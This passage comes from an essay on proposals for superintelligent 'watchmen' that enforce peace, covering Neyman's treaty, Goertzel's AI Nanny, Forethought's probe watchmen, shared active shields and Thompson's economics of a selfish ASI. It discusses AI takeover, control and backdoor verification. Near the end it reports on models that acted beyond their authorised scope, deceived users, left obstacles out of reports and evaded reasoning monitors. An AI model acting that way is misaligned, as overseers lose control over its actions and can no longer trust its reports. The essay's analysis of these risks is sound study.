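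Another commenter asked what the watchman would do if a state began to massacre a regional ethnic group and the region tried to secede. Something close to this happened in 1971, when the Pakistani army began a campaign of mass killing in East Pakistan after a party based there won a national election. India went to war in December, Pakistan surrendered within two weeks, and the region became Bangladesh.

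Under Neyman's rules the watchman would presumably have blocked the Indian army, so it would have had to stop the killing itself. If it had waited until the deaths clearly amounted to genocide, a great many people would have died first. Disarming Pakistani soldiers in the east would have ended the government's rule there and in effect granted independence. If the watchman had left the soldiers enough weapons to govern, they could have continued the persecution more slowly. It might have required a new election or put the region under temporary protection, but either choice would have made it responsible for how East Pakistan was governed.

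If the threshold were known, a government could keep its killings just below it to avoid intervention, while rebels who wanted the watchman's help might try to provoke a massacre.

### When war is no longer the last resort

The first comment on Neyman's post concerns what happens when countries fail to agree. Negotiators compare a deal with their best alternative to it, and for states that alternative has often been war. If the watchman forbids war, another alternative has to replace it, and each country's share of any future deal will depend on what that alternative is.

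Suppose two countries both want a territory worth 100. The stronger one would win a war 70% of the time, and fighting would do 60 worth of damage to each of them. War is then worth 70 − 60 = 10 to the stronger country and 30 − 60 = −30 to the weaker. A settlement avoids the total damage of 120. If they split this gain equally, the stronger gets 10 + 60 = 70 and the weaker gets −30 + 60 = 30.

The same method gives very different deals under other last resorts:

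| What happens if talks fail | Stronger country's share | Weaker country's share |
|---|---|---|
| They fight | 70 | 30 |
| The weaker country keeps the territory it already holds | 0 | 100 |
| Nobody may use the territory | 50 | 50 |
| Each keeps what it can occupy first, and the stronger can occupy 90 | 90 | 10 |

The stronger country would reject the second rule if this were the only dispute, since even certain war is worth 10 to it. It might accept the third. If the chance that talks end in war is *w*, it expects 70 − 60*w* without the watchman, which is less than 50 when *w* is above one third. Strong countries therefore have a reason to sign only if they think a very costly war is fairly likely or if the treaty gives them enough elsewhere.

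The commenter thought that keeping existing property rights and banning war would be a reasonable last resort on Earth. Nobody owns other galaxies, though, and the choice between the last two rules in the table could decide who gets most of the universe. A large enough gain from peace might persuade everyone to compromise. But they would have to agree before building the watchman, because they couldn't tell whether the treaty was good for them without knowing what would replace war. Neyman's plan was meant to postpone such questions. This objection seems the most serious in the thread, because it applies even if the watchman is perfectly aligned with its rules.

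### What could restrain the watchman

Neyman's first safeguard is a written specification of the watchman's duties, which the major powers would negotiate. This limits the watchman's scope, but it would limit its reach only if it also included rules on where the watchman may look and what information it may keep. Governments that fear a surprise attack would have reason to make those rules loose.

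The second is verification, which would let each power check that the builders had trained the watchman on the agreed text and hadn't hidden a back door in it. Neyman hopes to get at least about halfway to this ideal, with governments that mostly trust the process. Without verification, the written limits would offer very little protection, though verification doesn't itself narrow the watchman's scope or reach. It may also fail to show that the watchman is neutral. One commenter pointed to experiments in which training an AI on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also changed how it behaved elsewhere, and inferred that a watchman would pick up values and goals beyond its job.

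Someone also has to interpret the specification. Neyman suggests a panel of humans, AIs or humans with AI advisers. The watchman could instead simulate such a panel and do what its members would agree on, or it could work out a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their strength. A real panel could narrow or widen the watchman's scope. A watchman that simulates the panel would judge its own case, like Hobbes's king. Because the bargain would follow the powers' strength, it would give nothing to the journalist in prison.

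Another commenter doubted that the great powers would accept any impartial judge, since they have rarely deferred to human ones. The United States, for example, refused to pay reparations after the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, and China rejected an international tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea in 2016. Unlike those courts, a watchman could enforce its judgments, which would solve the problem of compliance but give governments a stronger reason not to agree to one.

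Neyman would let the major powers amend the watchman's duties, or retire it, by consensus. If each of five powers had an independent 80% chance of approving a needed correction, all five would approve it only about a third of the time. A power that benefited from the mistake would probably never approve the correction. The consensus rule also protects powerful states from one another much better than it protects anyone else. Governments disagree about borders, but many would like help against separatists and dissidents, so they could agree to add that to the watchman's duties, and their citizens would have no veto.

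He warns against naming the United States and China in the amendment rules, because those countries may not matter in a hundred years. He credits Rose Hadshar with comparing this to an old treaty that still gave great power to the Vatican. A rule based on population or wealth would avoid this problem, though countries would then have a reason to dispute the figures.

Retiring the watchman would end both its scope and its reach. But the race to build an ASI could then start again immediately, so countries that expected to lose the race would vote against retirement. Neyman hopes that countries might freely form a world government before retirement, much as the American states formed a union. Citizens would then need some way to restrain that government.

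One of his variations would make the watchman much weaker. If countries won't give it enough force to stop an army, it could rely on diplomacy. It would still need to know a great deal, but it couldn't overpower anyone, and a government determined to invade could ignore it.

### A guardian with an end date

Long before Neyman, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary guardian. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he imagined an AI about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would watch the world through surveillance systems and control a huge number of robots in order to delay the Singularity, a period of runaway progress driven by machines smarter than people, until humanity knew how to make it go well. A 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considered an AI that would prevent the Singularity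 forever.

The Nanny has many more duties than the watchman. Goertzel wanted it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods, and to stop technologies that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Its goals would also require it to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

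A deadline has an advantage over retirement by consensus, since no government can veto it. But it works badly if people pick the wrong date. If they learned how to build a safe successor after 20 years, they would have to wait up to 180 more, which Goertzel thought they could bear. If they still hadn't learned how after 200 years, he suggested launching the Nanny again, so it might become permanent if people kept renewing it.

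According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a fully benevolent AI. Goertzel disagreed because he thought it far harder to keep an AI's goals stable while it makes itself vastly more intelligent, which the Nanny wouldn't do. Neyman's watchman doesn't have this advantage, since it has to keep improving itself to stay ahead of its rivals. He avoids the objection by assuming that researchers have already solved alignment. A commenter asked why researchers shouldn't then build an AI that makes people's lives go as well as possible. Neyman could answer that governments may agree on preventing invasions even if they have different views of the good life.

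Goertzel admitted he found the Nanny odious, but he thought the alternatives were worse. He also considered whether its developers might secretly program it to obey only them. His first answer was that they would be afraid to, because anyone who suspected this might capture and torture them for the password. He added that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the risk. He replied only "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw soon after the Nanny took control, when nobody could undo the mistake.

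## A night watchman in every space colony

Neyman's watchman would stop anyone who tried to settle the stars too early. But people will presumably want to go eventually, and a watchman on Earth couldn't supervise them after they left. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) therefore proposes putting a superintelligent watchman on every probe that leaves the solar system. Each watchman would arrive with the first settlers, stay stronger than they are, and enforce a short code that applies everywhere.

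The idea comes from a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released in July 2026. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course rather than predicting it, and Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the scenario as a call to slow everything down. The supplement, which discusses how people might govern space, suggests in passing that every probe carry a watchman to stop the new colony from launching its own probes "to seize space resources that belong to others". Forethought expanded on this suggestion, adding more duties and considering what they would cost. It doesn't claim that the idea is new. Avi Parrack had sketched a similar system in a forum comment, and researchers at Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute had had similar ideas.

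### Too far away to punish

Without a watchman, Forethought expects "galactic anarchy", in which anyone can take their robots to another star and live there under any rules they like. This would resemble Alexander's archipelago, but with far more communities and no UniGov. Some people would welcome it. The investor Peter Thiel, for example, has written that outer space offers a limitless possibility of escape from world politics.

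Governments on Earth mostly punish crimes after they happen, which doesn't work over such distances. Suppose someone conquers a settled galaxy 2.5 million light-years away, about as far as Andromeda. The news takes 2.5 million years to arrive, and a fleet needs at least as long to get there. In the farmers' game, a penalty deters an attacker only if he expects to lose more from it than he gains by attacking, and few conquerors would worry about something that might happen in five million years. The inhabitants of each neighbouring galaxy would also prefer to let another galaxy send the fleet.

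Problems start at much shorter distances. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly how long a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A radio message to the nearest star takes more than four years.

Distance might also keep the peace if star systems are easier to defend than to attack. Each colony could then govern itself without much fear of its neighbours. Forethought still sees three dangers.

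If settlers may keep whatever they can grab, they might race one another, burning the energy of whole stars to launch more probes at closer to the speed of light. Forethought is unsure how much this would waste. But the fastest settlers would end up with most of the universe, and they might be people who care about little except acquiring more of it.

One colony might also destroy all the others. Physicists have speculated that empty space could collapse into a more stable state, a process known as false vacuum decay. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle in its path, so nobody could see it coming or defend against it. Starting one may be physically impossible, but Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that somebody with the most advanced technology possible could do it deliberately.

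Finally, a colony might create suffering on an enormous scale, as in Yudkowsky's hell polis, and strong defences would protect the torturers from rescuers.

Forethought argues that even if hell polises are very rare, some will exist because there will be so many colonies. It imagines billions of galaxies, each with millions of inhabited star systems. A billion galaxies with a million systems each would contain 10¹⁵ systems. If only one system in a billion ever became a hell polis, there would be a million hell polises.

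### Staying stronger than the colony

To prevent these things, the watchman has to be in place before they start and have what Forethought calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could defeat everyone else in the colony even if they combined against it.

Keeping that advantage takes continuous work. The watchman would monitor the colony's industry, because enough factories could produce weapons to overpower it. It would check that every new superintelligence either shares its aims or can't interfere with it. It would audit the use of computers and other resources to find forbidden projects. It would also stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the watchman or in violation of the rules against racing.

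The check on departing probes matters most, since one failure could lead to many more. If one colony escapes supervision and sends out ten unwatched probes, and every new colony does the same, the sixth round produces a million unwatched colonies. Watchmen sent after them might never catch up. Forethought concedes that slow probes, or probes that can't copy themselves, would be harmless even without a watchman, but nobody yet knows at what point probes become dangerous.

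These tasks already require wide reach, and Forethought suggests two optional ones that would extend it further. The first is enforcing contracts. Suppose Earl lives on Earth and Andy lives in Andromeda. Earl promises to spend some of his resources on hedonium, which is matter arranged to experience as much pleasure as possible, and in return Andy promises to run software copies of Earl. Earl would struggle to tell from Earth whether Andy's computers were running those copies or hedonium. If Andy cheated, Earl would keep his side of the bargain for two million years before finding out. A watchman at each end could inspect the computers and make both men keep their promises.

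Such a contract seems fairly harmless because nobody has to sign it, but the watchman would be examining Andy's computers for a private customer as well as for signs of catastrophe. Forethought also suggests that the watchman might collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research and defence against aliens, though Nozick, who set the limits of the night-watchman state, would have objected to taxes for research.

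### The arithmetic of prevention

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the general argument for this kind of enforcement. It compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but one may be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For example, if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials, cities would have survived only if somebody could stop nearly everyone who wanted to use one. Bostrom described an extreme solution in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and computers check the recordings for signs of danger, though he recognised that a tyrant could also use such a system.

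A rough calculation shows why prevention needs so much surveillance. Suppose that one in a million of the world's 8 billion people would attempt a catastrophic act each year, for a total of 8,000 attempts. If the enforcer misses each attempt with probability *m*, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *m*)⁸⁰⁰⁰. When *m* is small, this is about 8,000*m*. To keep that chance near 1%, the enforcer must miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

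A yearly risk of 1% isn't very safe either, because it compounds to about 63% over a century. The table shows how reliable the enforcer has to be under different assumptions.

| Situation | Attempts | Share it may miss for a total risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| One century | 800,000 | 1 in 80 million |
| One year, if deterrence stops 99% of attempts | 80 | 1 in 8,000 |

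Deterrence makes the job much easier, but it works worst on people who don't mind dying.

The enforcer will also suspect innocent people. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the population, it flags 8 million people. Even if it also flags all 8,000 real attackers, only about one suspect in a thousand is guilty. An enforcer that must catch almost every attacker will investigate people on weak evidence, including millions who have done nothing wrong.

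The enforcer wouldn't have to watch everyone if only a few people had the means. Suppose the act requires a very large factory and there are 10,000 of them. With the same 0.1% rate of false alarms, the enforcer would wrongly suspect ten factories, and everyone else could live unobserved. Forethought hopes that space will be like this, so that the watchman can monitor heavy industry and leave individuals alone. That depends mostly on physics, and nobody knows yet whether it will be possible.

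Forethought's reliability standard is far stricter than anything in the table. Forethought wants the watchmen to be 100% reliable, meaning that the expected number of failures across all civilisations and the whole future should be well below one. With 10¹⁵ star systems, an expected total of 0.01 failures allows each system only a one in 10¹⁷ chance of failure over its entire history.

Nobody could establish this by testing. To be 95% confident that an enforcer misses fewer than one attempt in 800,000, testers would need about 2.4 million realistic trials without a single miss. For one in 10¹⁷, they would need 300 million billion. Forethought therefore hopes to rely on backups, error correction and formally verified software. Engineers can prove mathematically that such software meets its specification, but not that the specification is right.

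### What counts as torture

Engineers might be able to precisely specify the rule about probes, since a probe either carries a working copy of the watchman or doesn't. They would find it much harder to specify what the watchman should count as torture or slavery.

The AI Futures Project concedes this in its supplement, saying that finding the precise bounds might take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI". A side note raises the question of what exactly makes an experience bad, and the supplement also raises the question of whether it matters if the experience is necessary for a very good life. These questions would come up in practice. A colony might put its teenagers through a painful initiation that most of them are later glad to have had. A historian might simulate a medieval famine in such detail that the simulated peasants feel hungry. Someone might sign a contract to work for a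 thousand years, which Nozick would have allowed but the watchman might have to treat as slavery.

A reader of the scenario raised two objections in an online discussion. The first was that if superintelligent systems can work out what torture is, they can probably solve most other problems in moral philosophy soon afterwards. The reader asked why the delegates negotiating the treaty on space wouldn't first ask the systems what an ideal civilisation looks like. The second objection was that the plan never explains how the systems became good at philosophy, as though this came automatically with superintelligence.

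One of the scenario's authors largely agreed. He thought the AIs might be able to solve nearly all of these problems and that it was basically right to use them that way, but the team had also wanted to describe some concrete solutions. He agreed that making AIs philosophically competent may be very hard, and he wished the team had thought and written about it more carefully. He hoped that, in the scenario, people have many years to work on this with AIs of roughly human ability.

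If the AIs are competent enough to define torture, there is less reason to keep the code short. If they aren't, every colony will be subject to the same mistaken definition, and nobody there will be able to overrule it. Negotiators might still prefer a short code, because they could agree that torture is wrong while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

Forethought avoids some of the difficulty by prohibiting only *astronomical* suffering. A watchman doesn't need a perfect theory of pain to recognise a colony that tortures trillions of people. It could ignore the initiation, but it could also ignore a colony that tortures a few thousand people, just as Neyman's watchman ignores a government that imprisons journalists.

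### Who owns the galaxies

The code also protects property, so somebody has to decide who owns what. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, people receive claims to resources in space and may trade them for assets on Earth. The rich can therefore buy other people's galaxies, and the distribution of wealth before superintelligence permanently shapes who owns the universe.

One critic thought this the worst part of a future he otherwise found very good. He argued that the difference between owning one galaxy and a thousand would be lifespan rather than luxuries. People who exist as software need energy to go on living, so a thousand times as much energy could let someone live about a thousand times as long. The poor of that future would be rich by today's standards, but they would still die much earlier than they had to, because of how much money people happened to have in one particular decade. He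 also thought the prospect would make people reckless now. If everyone expects to keep whatever they hold when superintelligence arrives, they have a reason to grab as much as they can and to oppose safety measures that might delay its arrival.

On Earth, the poor can vote for higher taxes and, as a last resort, revolt, but nobody could revolt against the watchman. Unless the code allowed for redistribution, the people with one galaxy each could get another only by buying it. Hale's point about ordinary states applies with much more force here, because by protecting property the watchman would be deciding who has power over whom, possibly for billions of years. Another reader thought the gap would keep growing, because people who own more can use their wealth to get the rules changed in their favour.

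The critic suggested banning people from selling or pledging their shares, as many countries ban the sale of organs. He pointed to Russia in the 1990s, where citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people soon controlled much of the economy. He also suggested allocating only the space within 1,000 light-years now and leaving the rest for later generations. The Milky Way alone is about 100,000 light-years across, so this would leave nearly all of space unallocated. The supplement includes a similar idea, in which people distribute 10% of the resources immediately, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium.

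These rules seem fairer, but they would give the watchman more to do. To enforce a ban on sales, it would have to read private contracts and decide whether a thousand-year lease is really a sale. One critic also pointed out that people could claim extra shares in later rounds by copying themselves, as they could have done under Yudkowsky's Sysop, and proposed treating all the copies as one person. The watchman would then need a record of who is a copy of whom.

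All of this assumes that property rights survive the arrival of superintelligence. The essay *On owning galaxies* dismisses that expectation as a failure of imagination. A watchman would be one way to preserve those rights, but only if people can build one that does what they intend.

### What Forethought admits it would cost

Forethought calls its own scheme a lock-in event. If the code is too broad and too hard to change, it could prevent moral progress, but if it is too narrow or too easy to change, someone will get around it or rewrite it.

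It therefore wants people to think for a long time before launching anything, and it would let legitimate authorities send the watchmen updates. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, the watchmen in every star system would adopt it. But an update from Earth would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, so people there might still be living under a rule that Earth repealed two million years earlier. As the universe expands, the most distant colonies will eventually stop receiving messages. Anyone who could forge an update, or win a single vote, would also control every colony that received the update. Forethought expects few updates about new physical dangers, because science should be nearly complete before people leave the solar system. One reader proposed a trial period first, in which people's resources would increase tenfold at a time and everyone would see what went wrong before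 the next increase.

If every watchman runs the same software, a single flaw could also affect every colony at once, and the colonists can't resist a watchman that malfunctions. Forethought considers using several different designs, but this reduces some dangers and increases others. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every colony is unprotected. With ten designs, there is almost no chance that all of them fail, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Ten designs are therefore better against torture, which stays within the colonies where the watchman has failed, but worse against vacuum decay, because one unprotected colony is enough to destroy the rest.

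Forethought also accepts that some people would find the future less valuable because of the surveillance. It thinks the watchman might have to monitor every large industrial site in a star system. It would enforce some laws with less intense monitoring, since a few people evading galactic taxes would not be a disaster. Forethought hopes the watchman could watch only heavy industry, but that would work better for detecting probes and superweapons than for detecting suffering. Torturing trillions of simulated people would presumably take huge computers, which the watchman could find and audit. Torturing one might take only a computer that fits in a cupboard, so enforcing a ban on all torture would require the watchman to search even spaces that small.

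The watchmen could switch themselves off once people have settled every star they can reach and the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another, because a disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the others. Forethought thinks that most of the people who ever live might live after this point, so only a small fraction would ever have had a watchman. It concedes that this wouldn't prevent suffering. A colony could build a hell polis once its watchman had switched off, and its neighbours would be too far away to find out.

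### The condition

Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal unless there were strong guarantees that the watchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It doesn't think any government today should have this kind of power, because a system that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. But it expects people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits.

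Current systems are a long way from this. In September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. One reason was poor "scope authorization". The model went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell users accurately what it had done.

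Britain's AI Security Institute had found similar behaviour in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs of the institute's simulated cybersecurity exercises. Sometimes it concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests, and the model may have suspected it was in a simulation.

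OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company had only recently resumed training its most capable models, with their internet access cut off. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring.

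None of these models resembles the provably secure system Forethought has in mind, so their failures don't show that such a system is impossible. OpenAI also caught the problems with GPT-6.1 before releasing it. But a watchman might still face the trade-off that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. She said developers have to find the right line between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from being lazy when it meets an obstacle.

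Suppose a watchman suspects that a factory is building a device to trigger vacuum decay, and the evidence is in a room that the code doesn't clearly allow the watchman to enter. If it stays out, the device may destroy the universe. But entering would exceed its remit, and it could use the same reasoning to justify entering the next room.

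## Enforcement shared among many parties

Nobody in the star system would be strong enough to remove one of Forethought's watchmen if it entered a room that its code put off limits. Some writers would avoid this by dividing enforcement among many parties, each strong enough to help restrain the others but too weak to rule them. An economist has also argued that even a selfish superintelligence would refrain from robbing people if they could take their work elsewhere.

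### Civilisation without a ruler

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann disagree with Yudkowsky and Bostrom about what to do if a single AI might suddenly take over the world. Yudkowsky and Bostrom tried to work out what goals such an AI should have. Peterson and colleagues think this repeats the mistake of political philosophers, who spent centuries asking who should rule and made progress only when they asked whether anybody had to rule alone.

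Their alternative starts from the claim that civilisation is already a superintelligence. They borrow a 1988 thought experiment in which someone passes problems through a window into a closed box. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy but can't do much else. A box containing an intelligent person can solve many more problems, and one containing an industrial civilisation can solve vastly more than that. By this test, civilisation is far more intelligent than any of its members.

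This superintelligence consists of people, companies and computer programs that make requests of one another, and nobody chose a goal for it. When a baker sells a loaf, she prefers the money and her customer prefers the bread, so both are better off. If nobody else loses, economists call the change Pareto-preferred. Peterson and colleagues think civilisation tends, imperfectly, to grow in Pareto-preferred directions, so it serves human interests without anyone having to define them. They want AIs to join it as many separate participants working for different people. They also argue that anyone able to give a single AI the right goals could use the same ability to prevent it from taking over.

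Hale thought voluntary exchange was less innocent than this account implies, since a hungry worker's bargain with a landowner is voluntary in the same sense. But Peterson and colleagues claim only that a designed replacement for civilisation would probably be worse, not that civilisation is fair.

Their model is the American constitution. Its framers had to build an institution far more powerful than any person, out of people they didn't trust. They set its parts against one another to prevent tyranny and made little attempt to give it ideal goals. They accepted that it would be slow.

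### Watchers that watch one another

Voluntary cooperation doesn't stop someone making a plague in a garage. Peterson and colleagues therefore also want an "active shield", a network of sensors and machines that detects and stops attacks. Many parties would run parts of it, and each part would monitor the others. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of its later book *Gaming the Future*, explains how this might work.

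Ten countries could each run a tenth of the shield. Sensors in laboratories would record what the equipment makes and encrypt the records. Software would compare the records with warning signs that all ten countries had agreed on, and would reveal nothing to anyone unless it found a match, much as a bomb-sniffing dog reports only whether a bag contains explosives. If there were a match, robots would stop the work. If one country's robots started attacking people, the other nine countries would act together to shut them down.

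This avoids Hobbes's endless chain of judges because each of the nine watchers answers to all the others. But nobody can overrule them if they agree on something terrible.

Sharing the shield among ten countries also doesn't reduce its power over ordinary people. Peterson and colleagues at the Foresight Institute write that it would hold "an effective monopoly of force", and it would require as much surveillance as Neyman's watchman. Governments can monitor nuclear weapons fairly easily because hardly anyone has a private reason to handle uranium. But dangerous biology or nanotechnology could fit inside a house, so Peterson and colleagues doubt that homes can stay private. They think people should be "aghast" at this much surveillance, and they fear that the shield would itself be a permanent military takeover. They propose it because they expect automated surveillance and enforcement to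 come anyway, perhaps with no internal controls.

Anyone who can build a shield with safeguards can also leave them out, and an American precedent suggests that the controls may not last. William Binney, a senior official at the National Security Agency, started a monitoring system called ThinThread that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to connect them with serious crime. The agency dropped it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections.

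Mutual monitoring also works better against violence than against spying. The other nine countries can see if one country's robots attack, but they may not notice if it secretly copies what its sensors record, because the system is designed to keep those records secret. Cryptography might let each country prove it followed the rules without revealing the data, but the proposal describes this as the hard part of the design.

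### Off-switches and missiles

A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence would control a single resource, the computing power needed to train and run advanced AI. States would first set up a powerful international agency, which is more centralisation than the Foresight writers would like.

The agency would track advanced chips from the factory onwards and gather most of them at a few closely guarded sites. It would develop the most capable AIs there, let member states use them for approved purposes, and monitor everything that passed between the AIs and the outside world. If a state refused an inspection, for example, the agency could cut off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and eventually to much of its general computing power. Harsher penalties would require more votes.

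States would also have powers that the agency couldn't block. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off a computing site remotely. In an extreme case, a single state could destroy a site with missiles, so the agency would put its sites far from cities to limit deaths.

The same powers are supposed to keep the agency from becoming a tyrant. If its leaders tried to take over the world with their AIs, states could switch off the computers, or bomb them if the switches failed. The agency could use advanced AI itself only for a few purposes, such as safety research and defence. Its leaders would serve fixed terms, a parliament could dismiss them, and a large enough minority of states could pause AI development against the leaders' wishes.

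It is hard to decide how many states should be able to switch off a site. Take ten states, and say that each has a 50% chance of acting against a project that really is dangerous, and a 10% chance of acting against a harmless one, whether by mistake or out of rivalry. If they decide independently, the threshold has these effects:

| States needed | Chance that they act against a dangerous project | Chance that they act against a harmless one |
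|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 7% |
| 6 of 10 | 38% | 0.01% |

The proposed 30% does well on these figures. But allies don't decide independently, and a bloc of three could switch off any site it chose. The top row describes missile strikes, which any state with suitable missiles could launch alone. If all ten had them, a dangerous project would almost never survive, but one of the ten would probably also attack a harmless project. Under the proposal, a strike is a last resort after trade restrictions, cyberattacks and sabotage, and the plan depends on nuclear-armed states such as France being able to deter retaliation. Its author is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

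The agency would also have to inspect more computers over time, because people need fewer chips to build a dangerous AI as algorithms improve. If the number falls by two-thirds every year, a system that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 400 in five years and fewer than two in ten years. An agency that started by inspecting a few enormous data centres would eventually have to inspect home computers.

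Only governments would hold the switches, so if a government used an approved AI to persecute a journalist, she would have to persuade other governments to act for her, as she would under Neyman's treaty.

### A superintelligence that would rather tax than rob

Both plans require governments to cooperate before anyone has an overwhelming advantage. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) considers what might happen if such plans failed and people had to live with a superintelligence that cared nothing for them. He applies economic theories about how strong rulers treat weak subjects.

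Thompson imagines a superintelligence (ASI) that might want to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own and produce. It gives no weight to their welfare and chooses whatever best serves its goal. In his simplest case, governments are still able and willing to punish theft, so the ASI buys the zinc. He then considers an ASI too strong for anyone to punish.

People may still be able to flee. Suppose several equally strong ASIs each control a region, and people can move their production between regions. If an ASI takes everything, say it gets 10 this year but only 2 in each later year, because people have moved much of their production away. If it takes a smaller share, people stay and it gets 6 every year.

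Its choice depends on its patience, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values something next year compared with the same thing now. Taking a share every year is worth 6/(1 − δ) to it, and taking everything is worth 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, these come to 60 and 28, so it takes only a share. If δ is 0.25, they come to 8 and about 10.7, so it takes everything.

Thompson writes *S* for what the ASI gets by seizing everything, *T* for its regular share, and *s* for what it gets each year after a seizure. It holds back if

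δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

In the example, δ has to be at least 0.5. Weingast's merchants restrain a greedy town in much the same way. But if the ASIs collude, people have no better alternative to switch to.

People who can't leave face a monopolist, and here Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's distinction between roving and stationary bandits. A roving bandit takes everything from a village, because another bandit will probably rob it next month. A stationary bandit controls the village and expects to rob it for years, so he leaves people enough to plant the next crop. He also drives away other bandits, because he can't tax what they have stolen. A purely selfish ruler may therefore prevent a good deal of coercion by others.

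The same inequality applies to the monopolist, but *s* is now low because people who have lost everything produce little. Thompson expects an ASI to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate, because people who trusted it would produce more.

He extends this argument to slavery. A patient owner would feed, educate and heal slaves if that made them more productive. This gives slaves some protection against pointless cruelty, but none against cruelty that increases output. Many cotton planters in the American South, who had a large stake in what their slaves produced, whipped them to make them produce more.

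In Thompson's bleakest case, the ASI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to leave something for later. It would take any surplus people produced, so they produce only enough to live on, which isn't worth stealing. The ASI still wants zinc, and since there is none to steal, it can pay people in advance to make some. If it gets 5 from this trade on delivery and 4 from ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere, it will pay as long as it values a later delivery at 4/5 or more of an immediate one. Thompson writes this as β ≥ *I*/*E*, where β measures the ASI's patience over this shorter wait, *I* is its payoff from ignoring people and *E* is its payoff from trading. He adapted the idea from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

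In this case, Thompson's ASI can steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but it can't threaten them, which is the most obvious thing a bandit might do. A real bandit could tell the villagers to mine zinc or die, and so take work they hadn't yet done, as slave owners always have. The game also ends before the ASI can take back its payment. People would be safer if it paid them in something they could use up quickly, such as food.

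### When people have nothing to sell

All three limits depend on the ASI wanting what people produce. Thompson defends this assumption with the principle of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary may still employ him because her time is worth more in court. Likewise, an ASI that could produce zinc better than people might still leave zinc production to them because it had more valuable uses for its computing power.

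Comparative advantage can explain why trading with people is better than ignoring them, but not why it is better than taking the land and energy they live on. Suppose the ASI in the earlier example could remove everyone from the zinc mines and earn 8 a year with its own machines. Then *s* rises from 2 to 8, which is more than the 6 it would get by taxing people. It would hold back only if δ were at least 2, which is impossible because δ can't be greater than 1. Patience makes things worse for people, because a more patient ASI cares more about the later years in which it would earn 8 instead of 6.

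Fleeing no longer helps either, because rival ASIs have no use for refugees whose work is worth less than their upkeep. An ASI also won't pay in advance for something it doesn't need. Thompson discusses a self-sufficient ASI that has little reason to steal from people but might harm them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but they would have to own something it wanted.

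Peterson and colleagues expect human skills to lose most of their value once AI surpasses people, so they want everyone to own capital. They support "Inheritance Day", a 1986 proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to give every living person an equal share of the unclaimed resources in space. They would release most of each share gradually, to give people time to learn to manage it. But the ASI Thompson describes would seize capital as readily as it would seize zinc, and Drexler himself thought the plan needed active shields to protect the owners from theft. The shares could let people live without selling their labour, but only as long as the enforcers respected their property.

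### Quarrels, conspiracies and errors

Shared enforcement could fail before it begins. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognise a decisive lead in AI only in hindsight, so rival states have an incentive to attack before they are sure. It proposes a shared AI programme under joint oversight. Peterson and colleagues' shield has the same problem. A country that could switch on its own part early might dominate the others, and they might attack first to prevent this. Peterson and colleagues want every country to start at the same moment, but concede they have no simple answer if one won't wait.

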